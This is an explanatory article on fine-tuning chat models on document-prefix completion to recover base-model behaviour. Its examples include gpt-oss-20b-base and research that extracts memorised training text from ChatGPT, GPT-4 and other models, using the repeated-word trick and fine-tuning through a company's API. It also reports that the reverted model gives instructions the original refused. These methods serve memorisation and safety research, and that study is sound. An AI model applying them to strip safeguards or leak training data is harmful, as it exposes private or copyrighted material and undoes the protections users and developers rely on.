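# Removing assistant behaviour from language models by fine-tuning on document-prefix completion

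## What is assistant behaviour, and what would count as removing it?

Prefix-completion fine-tuning trains a chat model further on ordinary documents, such as web pages and articles, so that it continues a piece of text instead of replying to it. Given the first half of a news report, a chat model will often respond with a summary or a question about what the user wants done with it. After the extra training, it writes the second half. Researchers have used the method to find out what text chat models have memorised, and to approximate the model that existed before assistant training when the developer never released it. Whether the method removes the assistant depends on what the assistant consists of and what counts as removal.

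### From next-token prediction to a chat model

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

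Pretraining comes first. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text (trillions of tokens, for a large current model) and at each position compares the prediction with the token that really came next. Training changes the weights so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token at position t | all tokens before t)

The sum runs over all positions in the text, and it is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that occurred. A model trained only in this way is a base model.

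A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then "What is the capital of Spain?", because such questions often appear in quizzes. A chat model says that the capital is Paris, and stops. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows real base-model outputs of this kind. Given the line "List three causes of World War I.", Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small base model from the French company Mistral, produced a homework-help page, complete with user IDs and timestamps. Larger base models do this too. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the RLHF Book, includes an example in which Meta's far larger Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplies George W. Bush,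 then goes on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Base models can answer questions simply by continuing text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that a base model given the prompt "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" may continue with "Paris", since that is how such text usually goes on. A chat model differs in that it answers even when nothing in the text calls for an answer.

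Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into a chat model, produces that difference. Developers typically start with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on written examples of requests and good replies. Reinforcement learning follows. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to write replies that the second model scores highly. Some developers add training that rewards step-by-step reasoning before the final answer.

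Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Instruction tuning and prefix-completion fine-tuning are both examples, and both can use the same next-token loss as pretraining. Instruction tuning uses conversations, which push the model towards replying, while prefix-completion fine-tuning uses documents, which push it towards continuing the text.

### The chat template

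A chat model still receives one long sequence of tokens. Software converts the conversation into that sequence using a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies begin and end. Templates can differ even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* gives the examples of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, and Zephyr-7B, which puts a label with the speaker's role before every turn. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers.

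For many models, the last marker in the sequence opens the assistant's turn, and the model's reply is the continuation of the text from that point. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. So a chat model keeps at least some of its ability to continue somebody else's text after post-training, and it answers partly because of the template.

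This complicates the comparisons above. In the University of New Mexico examples, the base model received bare text and the chat model received text inside its template, so both the weights and the format differed. The outputs show what each model does in normal use. Measuring how much of the answering habit is in the weights would require running the chat model on bare text as well.

### The two parts of assistant behaviour

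Assistant behaviour has two separable parts: treating the input as a message to be answered, and answering it in the character of a helpful AI. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of one reverted model (a chat model after prefix-completion fine-tuning) distinguished them by saying that post-training teaches a model about the assistant character and also instils a strong default assumption that every input belongs to a conversation with that character.

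"Assumption" is shorthand here for a probability, and a rough formula makes the split easier to see:

p(output | input) = p(chat | input) × p(output | input, chat) + p(document | input) × p(output | input, document)

The factor p(chat | input) is the default assumption that the text is a chat. In a base model it is high for text laid out as a dialogue and low for the opening of a recipe. Post-training raises it to nearly one for almost all inputs. The factor p(output | input, chat) describes the assistant's character, including its tone, its refusals and its habit of using lists. Training on documents could greatly weaken the default assumption while barely changing the character. The model would then continue recipes but still respond as the old assistant whenever the input looked like a chat. The formula is an idealisation, because a real network computes the left-hand side directly and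 may not store the two factors in separate weights.

The assistant character comes partly from pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some representation of the people in it. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features, usually still work on a chat model after being trained on its base model. This suggests that post-training reuses most of the base model's features. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and this evidence concerns ordinary base and chat models, not reverted ones.

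A base model can already play a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a base model, prompted with fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful assistant, continued the pattern. If a reverted model acts like an assistant when prompted with a dialogue, that is therefore weak evidence that removal failed, because the original base model might have done the same. This is particularly true of recent base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that we can't rule out that models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs.

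Both parts can hide what a model has stored. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected 50 million tokens of output, and searched nine terabytes of web text for word-for-word matches at least 50 tokens (about 38 words) long. Such matches made up only 0.02% of the output. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to converse, the figure was at least 0.85%, some forty times higher.

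They attribute the gap to alignment, the training that makes a chatbot helpful and harmless, and suggest that the chat template may also contribute. Either part of assistant behaviour would produce such a gap, because the model would not continue the article if it took the snippet for a message, or if the assistant character declined to recite. The two effects can't be separated using these figures. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also had some post-training, so this isn't a comparison between a chat model and its own base model, and the two models are only presumably similar in size.

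### Three meanings of removal

The strictest definition of removing the assistant is restoring every weight in the network to its value at the end of pretraining. Checking this requires the original base model. Most purposes don't require restoring the exact weights, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights to different positions without changing the outputs.

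Recovering the old output distribution asks for less. The weights may differ, but for any given prefix (the opening stretch of a document) the reverted model should assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token as the base model did. One standard measure of the shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_base(token | prefix) × log [ p_base(token | prefix) / p_reverted(token | prefix) ]

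where the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree exactly, and a researcher would average it over many prefixes. The choice of prefixes matters. Two models could agree closely on encyclopaedia articles and part ways on dialogues or on requests for dangerous instructions, so "the same distribution" is an incomplete claim until one says on what text.

In the weakest sense, removing assistant behaviour means only that the model now continues a bare prefix by default, where it used to reply. A few document prefixes are enough to check this. The continuations may still not resemble the base model's. For example, the model might finish a short story in the bland, orderly prose it acquired in post-training.

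A model with the same weights as the base model has the same distribution, and a model with the same distribution has the same default behaviour. The reverse doesn't hold in either case. Much of the argument over reverted models comes from people having different meanings in mind. After Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, released a reverted model called gpt-oss-20b-base, critics questioned whether it was a base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), Morris replied that he had never claimed to have recovered the weights, only the base model's distribution "with some error". That is still a strong claim, and testing it requires measuring how large the error is and on which inputs, not just showing that the model continues text.

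The distribution is also the right standard for judging the assistant's return. Even a perfect copy of the base model would behave like a rudimentary assistant when the prompt sets one up. A reverted model that can never do this has lost something the base model had, while one that does it much more readily than the base model has kept something from post-training. Later sections test the method against each of the three meanings.

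### Why anyone wants a base model back

Some leading developers do not release the base models behind their main products. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are available only through interfaces the companies control. OpenAI published weights for its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but left out the base versions, an omission that Interconnects' *gpt-oss* says matters substantially for researchers. Other developers publish base models, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral with Ministral-3-8B, but not always for a whole family. According to Interconnects, Alibaba released base models for only some sizes of Qwen3.5.

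Researchers want base models for studying memorisation, for more varied output, and for finding out what post-training does. These uses do not all need the same kind of removal. For memorisation, changing the model's default behaviour can be enough. If a reverted model recites a page of a novel that was absent from its fine-tuning data, the page was in the chat model's weights, even if the reverted model differs from the original base model in other ways. Failure to recite is harder to interpret. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which like many memorisation studies tests only base models, warns that post-training may make a model more or less likely to reproduce training data. The same uncertainty applies to a reverted model, because it has been through post-training and then a further round of training.

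Research on the effects of post-training needs a reverted model to match the base model's distribution. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces where models acquire their tendency to give way under pressure from a user by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. A late checkpoint from a model's own post-training predicts most of the pattern of questions on which the finished model gives way. A model with the same base but different post-training predicts far less of it, and the base model predicts least. If the base model were unavailable and a reverted model had to stand in for it, any remaining trace of post-training would make the stand-in predict the finished model too well, and a weakness created by post-training would seem to come from pretraining.

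## How does training on text continuation change a chat model?

Prefix-completion fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining but far less text. It starts from the chat model's weights and updates them in small steps, usually a few hundred or a few thousand times.

### One training step

The trainer runs the model over a batch of documents. Suppose one of them begins "The ferry leaves the harbour at" and the next word is "noon". If the chat model gives "noon" a probability of 0.02, the loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss there falls to about 1.6.

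Training lowers L, the average of −log p(next token) over all the tokens the model is trained to predict. For each batch, the optimiser calculates how L would change with each trainable weight, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

The model turns a score for each token into a probability, p. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the token that really came next and p for every other token. A training step therefore raises the score of the true next token, such as "noon" in a timetable, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the chat model gave a high probability to starting a reply ("It looks like you've pasted a timetable"), the score of "It" is lowered the most. Assistant behaviour becomes less likely without anyone labelling it as a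 fault, because the documents rarely contain it at that point.

Which tokens count toward the training loss depends on the data format. In the raw-text format, the training data are plain documents with no chat markers, and normally every token counts. In the in-template format, the prefix becomes the user's message and the document text becomes the assistant's reply, all inside the chat template. This is in effect instruction tuning with documents in place of answers. Trainers who work with conversations often count only the reply, with the system message, markers and user's message serving only as context. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this when they instruction-tuned their models.

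The choice between raw documents and in-template records also affects how much of the loss bears on assistant behaviour. In a raw document of several thousand tokens, the model has to either reply or continue the text mainly near the start. After a page of a news report, a chat model probably already predicts more of the report, so most of the average loss comes from ordinary prose. Every in-template record contains a switch from the user's turn to the assistant's, so each example trains the model on what to do at that point.

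### The target is the corpus

It is tempting to think of this training as running post-training backwards. The mathematics describes something else. Write q(x) for the probability of a text x in the fine-tuning corpus and p(x) for the probability the model gives it. Over many documents the loss, taken per text, approaches the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

− Σ q(x) log p(x) = − Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

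The first part on the right is the entropy of the corpus. It contains no model weights, so training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model. Lowering the loss is therefore the same thing as lowering that divergence, and the minimum comes when the model reproduces the statistics of the corpus. (For the in-template format the same holds of the replies, given the messages before them.)

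The training loss does not depend on the original base model, which is no longer available. Suppose that after some prefix the corpus continues with "said" 70% of the time. The chat model gives "said" a probability of 90%, and the base model would have given it 80%. Training moves the chat model from 90% towards 70%. It passes through 80% on the way, but the loss does not show when it has matched the base model. If the base model's figure had been 60%, training would have moved the chat model towards 70% and never reached 60%.

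A trainer who had the base model could use it directly in the loss. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) describes a similar method for repairing the accuracy lost when developers store a model's weights in very few bits. The method trains a small correction by logit distillation, in which the model learns to match another model's scores over the vocabulary, to recover the original model's general abilities. Someone trying to revert gpt-oss has no base model to match, so they have to train on a corpus instead.

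A trainer can choose a corpus close to what the base model learned from. Zhang and colleagues did this in an experiment that predates gpt-oss. They instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for up to ten epochs (passes through the data), then tried to restore them by training on about 40,000 passages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They chose the most predictable passages, those with the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) under a LLaMA model, reasoning that such text was more likely to have been in its pretraining data. The restoring run lasted one epoch, or only about 156 steps, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 256 passages per batch.

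Perplexity on 10,000 separate passages returned to roughly the level of the original LLaMA-2. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest test to pass because the training directly lowers perplexity on web text. Two models can also have the same perplexity but assign different probabilities to the same text. Models restored after long instruction tuning scored below the base model on knowledge tests, even though their perplexity had recovered. The chat models had also been only lightly trained, with no reinforcement learning to undo.

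Choosing a matching corpus is harder for gpt-oss because OpenAI has not published the pretraining data. According to VentureBeat, critics suspect that the gpt-oss models were trained heavily on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. If that is true of pretraining, the original base model's output may have resembled web pages less than the output of a model trained on web pages does. A model that scores better on web text could then be a worse match for the base model.

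A trainer can also limit how far the model moves by stopping training early, using a small learning rate, or restricting which changes to the weights are possible. These methods all keep the reverted model near the chat model, so they help only if the base model is also nearby, in roughly the direction that training on the documents moves the model.

### Low-rank adaptation

The usual way of restricting the changes is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

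W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. Many versions, including the one in *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization*, also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. B normally starts as all zeros, so training starts from exactly the chat model.

A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix involves 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 update involves 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, less than 1% as many.

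For any input vector v, the update adds BAv to the layer's output. A reduces v to r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output that is always a combination of the same r directions. This kind of update can represent a broad shift, such as a push towards continuing documents, but has much less capacity for the contents of thousands of web pages.

A rank-16 update could still ruin the model if the entries of A and B grew large enough. The rank limits how varied the changes are, while the learning rate and the number of steps limit their size. A cautious trainer keeps all three low, as Jack Morris did with gpt-oss.

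### How Morris made gpt-oss-20b-base

Morris released gpt-oss-20b-base in August 2025, within two weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. According to VentureBeat, he first tried to get base-model behaviour out of gpt-oss with clever prompts, which didn't work. After talking to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, he instead treated restoring that behaviour as a small optimisation problem. If most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a small low-rank update might be enough to make it write free text again.

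Morris kept the documents as close as he could to the format of pretraining, intending the model to learn nothing new and only recover its general ability to generate text. But the loss does not distinguish between recovering an old ability and learning something new, so where FineWeb differs from OpenAI's corpus, training moves the model towards FineWeb. The size of this shift depends on how long the model was trained.

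According to OpenAI, the starting model, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that the MLP part consists of parallel networks called experts, in this case 32, and only a few of them process each token.

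The settings come from the model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, by jxm, which is Morris's username on Hugging Face:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | raw text, no chat template |
| Documents | samples from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text |
| Layers trained | MLP layers at 7, 15 and 23 |
| LoRA rank | 16 |
| Trained parameters | 60,162,048, or 0.3% of the total |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
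| Batch size | 16 sequences |
| Steps | 1,500 |
| Longest sequence | 8,192 tokens |

VentureBeat adds that Morris used about 20,000 documents and that training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.

At 16 sequences per step, 1,500 steps used 24,000 sequences. If each had been filled to 8,192 tokens, the model would have seen about 197 million tokens. Unless Morris packed several web pages into each sequence, the true figure is probably much lower, because most pages are far shorter than 8,192 tokens. Even 197 million is less than 0.02% of a trillion tokens, and large models pretrain on many trillions.

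The learning rate is also very low. With Adam, the most common optimiser, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. If Morris used Adam, 1,500 steps could have changed an entry of A or B by only about 0.003. Both the amount of text and the size of the steps are therefore consistent with a small change to the model.

The training run took four days, probably more because of the software than the task. It processed 197 million tokens at an average of at most 570 per second across all eight GPUs, which is slow for such hardware. Morris told VentureBeat that Hugging Face's framework often crashed and supported only some ways of training a mixture-of-experts model. He wrote his own program around it, which saved progress often and skipped batches that might overload the GPUs' memory.

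The parameter count on the card doesn't match the rest of the published description. Each expert in gpt-oss-20b has two matrices, one of 2,880 × 5,760 and one of 2,880 × 2,880, so a LoRA update of rank r on both needs 14,400 × r parameters. For 32 experts in three layers at rank 16, the total is about 22.1 million, but the card lists 60.2 million.

*Fine-tuning with gpt-oss and Hugging Face Transformers* (Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall, 2025), a tutorial that OpenAI published on the day gpt-oss came out, suggests an explanation. It shows how to make gpt-oss-20b reason in languages other than English. Its LoRA recipe trains the experts in layers 7, 15 and 23, the same three layers that Morris lists, and the attention matrices in all 24 layers. The tutorial uses rank 8, but at rank 32 the same recipe has 60,162,048 trainable parameters, exactly the number on the card.

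That is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely Morris adapted the tutorial's code, and the run behind the parameter count trained attention throughout the network at twice the stated rank. The count may also come from a different run than the one he released. Morris merged the update into the model, storing each W + BA as a single matrix, so anyone could settle the matter by subtracting OpenAI's published weights from his.

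The model card suggests that changing three MLP layers was enough to turn off the assistant, which would be a striking result. Given the discrepancy, until someone checks the weights, it is safer to conclude that a small low-rank update was enough, possibly one that touched every layer. There is also no sign that assistant behaviour is located in layers 7, 15 and 23. Beeching and colleagues offered them as an example and encouraged readers to try others.

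### Training through a company's fine-tuning service

Morris could feed plain documents to gpt-oss because he had its weights. Outsiders could fine-tune a model such as gpt-3.5-turbo only through OpenAI's service. A customer uploads example conversations, OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then sends messages to that copy. The customer writes the messages but never sees the weights and cannot control the markers that the service puts around the messages.

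Nasr and colleagues worked within these limits in their study of memorised text. They wanted the chat model to revert to its pretraining objective, so they wrote conversations in which the user's message was the opening of a document and the assistant's reply was the document. A system message described the task as generating data that starts with a given prefix. They fine-tuned on 1,000 such conversations, which cost about $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $30 for GPT-4. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only under a limited programme for researchers.

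In the main version, the prefix was four to six tokens long, and the reply repeated it before continuing the text. If the fine-tuning service computes the loss only on the reply, the first few tokens it trains on are copied from the prefix, so the model learns to repeat the prefix and then extend it. In experiments with longer prefixes, the reply began where the prefix ended, which is closer to what a base model does.

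OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, but Nasr and colleagues guessed that it used something like LoRA. They therefore used LoRA when they repeated the experiment on LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's openly available chat model, to see whether the method carried over to other chat models. They applied it to all the linear layers for ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times Morris's rate, on perhaps a twentieth as many documents. Their experiment and Morris's differ in at least the format, the strength of the training and the model, so comparing the results can't separate the effects of these differences.

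### What each format can and cannot change

The loss can be split up by context. For the next token after each prefix,

average divergence = Σ q(prefix) × D( q(next | prefix) ‖ p(next | prefix) )

where the sum runs over every prefix in the training data and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A context that is common in the data has a large weight in the sum, and a context that never occurs has a weight of zero. Training can still change the model's behaviour in such a context, because all contexts share the same weights, but only as a side effect. Nothing in the loss determines how large the side effect is or which way it goes.

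In raw-text training, the chat template is a context of this kind. The documents contain none of its markers, so the loss directly trains the model to continue bare text and never to do anything different inside a conversation. Consistent with this, Morris warns in the model card that the model will not work as a base model if the user applies the chat template. With the template, he says, it still seems to do its original job, though he expects somewhat worse performance. He instead has users put only a start-of-text marker before the prompt, as in the training data.

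In-template training, by contrast, includes the chat template's markers in every example. After training, the marker that opens the assistant's turn tends to introduce a document instead of an answer. This is the change needed for a closed model, because the service wraps every message in the template. The bare-text context gets no direct training, and outsiders can't prompt a closed chat model with bare text.

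Training inside the chat template has a weakness that training on raw text avoids. When every training conversation carries the same system message about continuing a prefix, the model can lower the loss by learning to continue text only when that instruction is present. It would then still be an assistant following an instruction. Sending the fine-tuned model the same prefixes with a different system message, or none, would test whether it continues text without the instruction. A trainer could also discourage this narrow solution by varying the system message during training or leaving it empty.

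In both formats, training has little direct effect on how the model handles rare kinds of content. Requests for dangerous instructions and polite exchanges with a helpful machine, for example, make up very little of a general web corpus, so they contribute little to the loss. Training can still change how the model handles them substantially. VentureBeat reports that gpt-oss-20b-base will give instructions that the original model would refuse to give, although web pages probably supplied few direct examples of this. Training the model to continue documents seems to have also changed how it responds to requests that the training data hardly covered.

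With open weights, a trainer can use bare text, chat-formatted text, or a mix of both. Mixing has a drawback if the aim is to match the original base model. That model presumably had little or no training on the chat markers, so training the reverted model to continue documents after them adds a behaviour the base model didn't have.

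## How is the training data built?

Turning a document into a training example requires deciding where to cut it and what to put around the pieces. Nasr and colleagues made these decisions twice, once for each of two kinds of experiment on ChatGPT. In one, they let the model write freely and searched its output for memorised text. In the other, they chose a particular document, such as a page of a book, and checked whether the model could finish it.

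### From document to record

Each of the 1,000 free-writing records had a prefix of four, five or six tokens, chosen at random, and a reply containing the whole document. The full system message was "You are a helpful assistant that generates data starting with a given prefix."

Tokens were counted with OpenAI's public tokeniser for GPT-3.5, so a prefix can stop partway through a word. In one published example, the prefix comes from the abstract of a plant-biology paper and ends with "intact vac" where the abstract has "intact vacuoles".

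To build the examples of finishing a known document, they again took 1,000 documents but kept only the first 5,000 characters of each. They cut each one at a random point between the 20th character and the halfway mark. The text before the cut became the user's message and the text after it became the reply. The system message was "Continue the user messages."

Take this invented notice, which is 143 characters long:

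The town library will close on Friday for repairs. Staff will move the children's books to the school hall, and the library will reopen in May.

With a five-token prefix in the free-writing format and a cut after 61 characters in the known-document format, it produces these records:

| Record | System message | User's message | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | You are a helpful assistant that generates data starting with a given prefix. | The town library will close | The town library will close on Friday for repairs. Staff will move the children's books to the school hall, and the library will reopen in May. |
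| Known document | Continue the user messages. | The town library will close on Friday for repairs. Staff will | move the children's books to the school hall, and the library will reopen in May. |
| Raw text | none | none | The whole notice, followed by an end-of-text token |

The raw-text record does not need to be split into a prefix and a completion. The model predicts "town" from "The", then "library" from "The town", and so on, so one record covers every prefix length. In the other two records, the model also trains on every position in the reply, but always with the chat markers and the user's message before it.

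### Prefix length and repetition

A short prefix allows many continuations. "The town library will close" could begin a news item, a novel or a letter of complaint, so short prefixes are useful for collecting varied output. They also matched the test prompts, which were again five-token snippets from Wikipedia. A long prefix narrows the possibilities, ideally to a single document, which gives the model the best chance of reproducing that document.

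Short prefixes probably also train more strongly against assistant behaviour. A chat model could mistake a five-word fragment for a hasty message from a user, and will often ask what the user meant. Even without extra training, it may well continue a 300-word passage from a novel that breaks off mid-sentence, because the passage looks much less like a message.

Varying the prefix length keeps the model from tying its new behaviour to one length. In the known-document format, the prefix of a document that fills all 5,000 characters averages about 1,260 characters, or roughly 250 tokens. Test prompts contained between a quarter and three quarters of the document, so about half of them covered a larger share of it than any training prefix did.

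The chat template may be a reason to repeat a short prefix in the reply. In an ordinary document, "uoles" comes directly after "vac". In a conversation, the template puts markers between the user's last token and the assistant's first, so a reply starting with "uoles" would follow a marker, which hardly ever happens in pretraining. If the reply starts again from the beginning of the document, "uoles" follows "vac" as usual. After a few copied tokens, the text just before each prediction looks like the opening of a document.

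Repeating the prefix in the reply would do more harm than good when the prefix is long. Up to half of each reply would be copied text, and a chat model can already copy, so much of the training would teach it nothing about continuing text. Copying would also spoil a search for memorised text that looks for 50-token matches, because 300 tokens copied from a book would count as a match, while five copied tokens would be too few to count on their own.

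Repetition makes it less clear where the model's output becomes a continuation of the document rather than an assistant's answer. In the free-writing record for the library notice, the reply starts with "The", as many assistant answers do, so the loss on that token may be small even before fine-tuning. The difference becomes clear only at "town" or "library", where a typical assistant answer would have used another word.

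### Where a document ends

In pretraining data, an end-of-text token usually separates one document from the next, so a base model assigns some probability at every position to the document ending there. To preserve this, a raw-text record should include the token where the original document ends. If the trainer leaves it out, the fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to stop, and it may keep generating text until the software cuts it off. Adding the token to a document that was shortened to fit a length limit teaches the model to stop mid-sentence.

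In the in-template format, the marker that closes the assistant's turn normally does this job. When a document exceeds the 5,000-character limit, the cut would usually put that marker in the middle of a sentence, after a reply of 500 to 1,000 tokens. This would have done little harm in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, which capped output at 512 tokens. It would matter more for a general substitute for a base model, but a trainer could leave out documents that are too long.

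Training on the ends of documents also helps remove the assistant's style. Chat models tend to finish with a neat conclusion, whereas web pages often end with phone numbers, copyright notices or user comments.

### How many documents

A thousand documents is a small set even for this kind of training, far fewer than Zhang and colleagues or Morris used.

A small fine-tuning set helps in studying memorisation because it makes it less likely that a passage the model reproduces was learned during fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues counted a match only if the text was absent from the fine-tuning data, and they checked how often the models repeated that data. After training on one of their datasets, DivergentSubset, gpt-3.5-turbo produced no 50-token stretch from it. GPT-4 produced 94, out of 195,382 distinct stretches, and those were meaningless lists of two-letter strings. The matching text therefore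 came from the chat models' earlier training.

For approximating a base model, a small set is more of a problem, because it includes few examples of any one kind of text.

### Which documents

Nasr and colleagues drew their training documents from three sources, including PileSubset and BooksSubset. PileSubset is a random sample from The Pile, a public collection from 2020 that includes general web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. BooksSubset, which they used in the known-document experiments, consists of snippets of published books.

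DivergentSubset consists of passages that ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) recited when asked to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model would drift into unrelated text, a small part of which matched web text word for word. About $200 worth of queries produced 27,171 different memorised passages, including software licences, alphabetical lists of countries, scientific abstracts and whole poems. Of these, 1,000 were used for training and others were kept for testing.

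Training on DivergentSubset brought out more memorised text than training on PileSubset in every chat model tested with both. One possible reason is that most of the training signal in DivergentSubset comes from the first few tokens, where the model has to start continuing the text instead of replying. Once ChatGPT is partway through a passage it has memorised, it already gives the true next token a probability close to one, so the later tokens barely change the weights.

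Alternatively, the model may learn a narrower habit of reciting memorised text whenever it can, because every reply in DivergentSubset is something ChatGPT had memorised. In that case, the fine-tuned model might recite more often than the original base model, which mostly writes new text. That wouldn't weaken the evidence of memorisation, but it would make DivergentSubset a poor choice for building a stand-in for the base model, and PileSubset a safer one.

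DivergentSubset also depends on an earlier method that makes a model recite memorised text. The repeated-word trick worked on gpt-3.5-turbo but not on GPT-4, so Nasr and colleagues trained GPT-4 on passages from ChatGPT. Those passages still worked better than PileSubset. Many of them are standard wording that appears across the web, and several models have probably memorised them.

### Human-written and synthetic text

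Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared human-written with machine-written training text more directly in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. This is not prefix completion, because the user's message contains a summary and a request for a passage of a certain length in an author's style, but not the opening of the passage.

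The researchers divided novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the models to turn the summaries back into the excerpts. For testing, they gave the models summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 attempts at each excerpt. Their main measure was the percentage of a book's words that the attempts reproduced in runs of at least five words, after removing phrases already in the prompt. Some five-word runs match by chance. Text that the fine-tuned models wrote for one book covered about 11% of an unrelated book on average.

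GPT-4o without fine-tuning covered about 7% of a test book. After training on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models covered an average of 49% of books by 32 other authors, with some unbroken runs of hundreds of words. Meta published both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could compare the stages of training. The base model covered as much as 92% of a book, and the chat model covered between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chat model on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

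They then changed the training text and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as training on Murakami. Training on SimpleStories, a collection of stories written by a language model, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long recited passages.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the training text works when it overlaps with the model's pretraining data. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in that data and the synthetic stories were not. This explanation is plausible and fits the strong results from DivergentSubset, where the overlap is certain for ChatGPT. But the texts differ in other ways. SimpleStories uses deliberately simple language, so the models may have learned to write simple prose, which would make Atwood's sentences less likely. Training on human-written novels published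 too recently to be in the pretraining data would separate these explanations. If such novels worked as well as Woolf's, overlap would not be the cause. The comparison also uses only one test book.

These results give some reason to worry about AI-written text in web crawls. The Pile predates ChatGPT by two years, so it contains little prose from chat models. FineWeb, the source for gpt-oss-20b-base, includes later crawls, in which chatbots wrote some of the articles, product descriptions and forum posts. Training on those pages teaches the model the chatbot style that the fine-tuning is supposed to remove.

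The effect of AI-written text depends on how much of the corpus it makes up and where it appears. If 5% of the documents came from chatbots, a model that fitted the corpus perfectly would sound like a chatbot mostly after prefixes that already sound like one, such as an article that opens with "In today's fast-paced world", rather than 5% of the time after every prefix. It would almost never do so when continuing a nineteenth-century letter. Published transcripts of conversations with chatbots are a more direct problem, because they contain the assistant character itself. The result with SimpleStories is weak evidence about a corpus that is only partly synthetic, because all of its training text was synthetic.

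A trainer can avoid most chatbot-written text by using only pages collected before the end of 2022. That makes sense for studying memorisation, but it may give a worse match to a recent base model whose pretraining data included such text.

Researchers have also tried to restore text continuation without training on documents. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on questions paired with answers to other questions, without the chat template. They wanted to move the models back towards continuing text and to confuse them, so that specially designed prompts would draw out more memorised text. They measured how often the models recited memorised text, which doesn't show whether the models had gone back to continuing ordinary documents.

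### Is the model just following an instruction?

Both in-template formats include a system message with an instruction to continue the text, so, as noted earlier, the model may still be acting as an assistant following an instruction. In the free-writing format, the system message also describes the model as "a helpful assistant".

High rates of recitation can't settle this, because a chat model can evidently regain access to memorised text and still do what the user asks. The models that Liu and colleagues trained recited long passages while responding to requests, since every prompt specified what to write, at what length and in whose style. Nasr and colleagues report no test of their fine-tuned models under a different system message, so their results fit either account.

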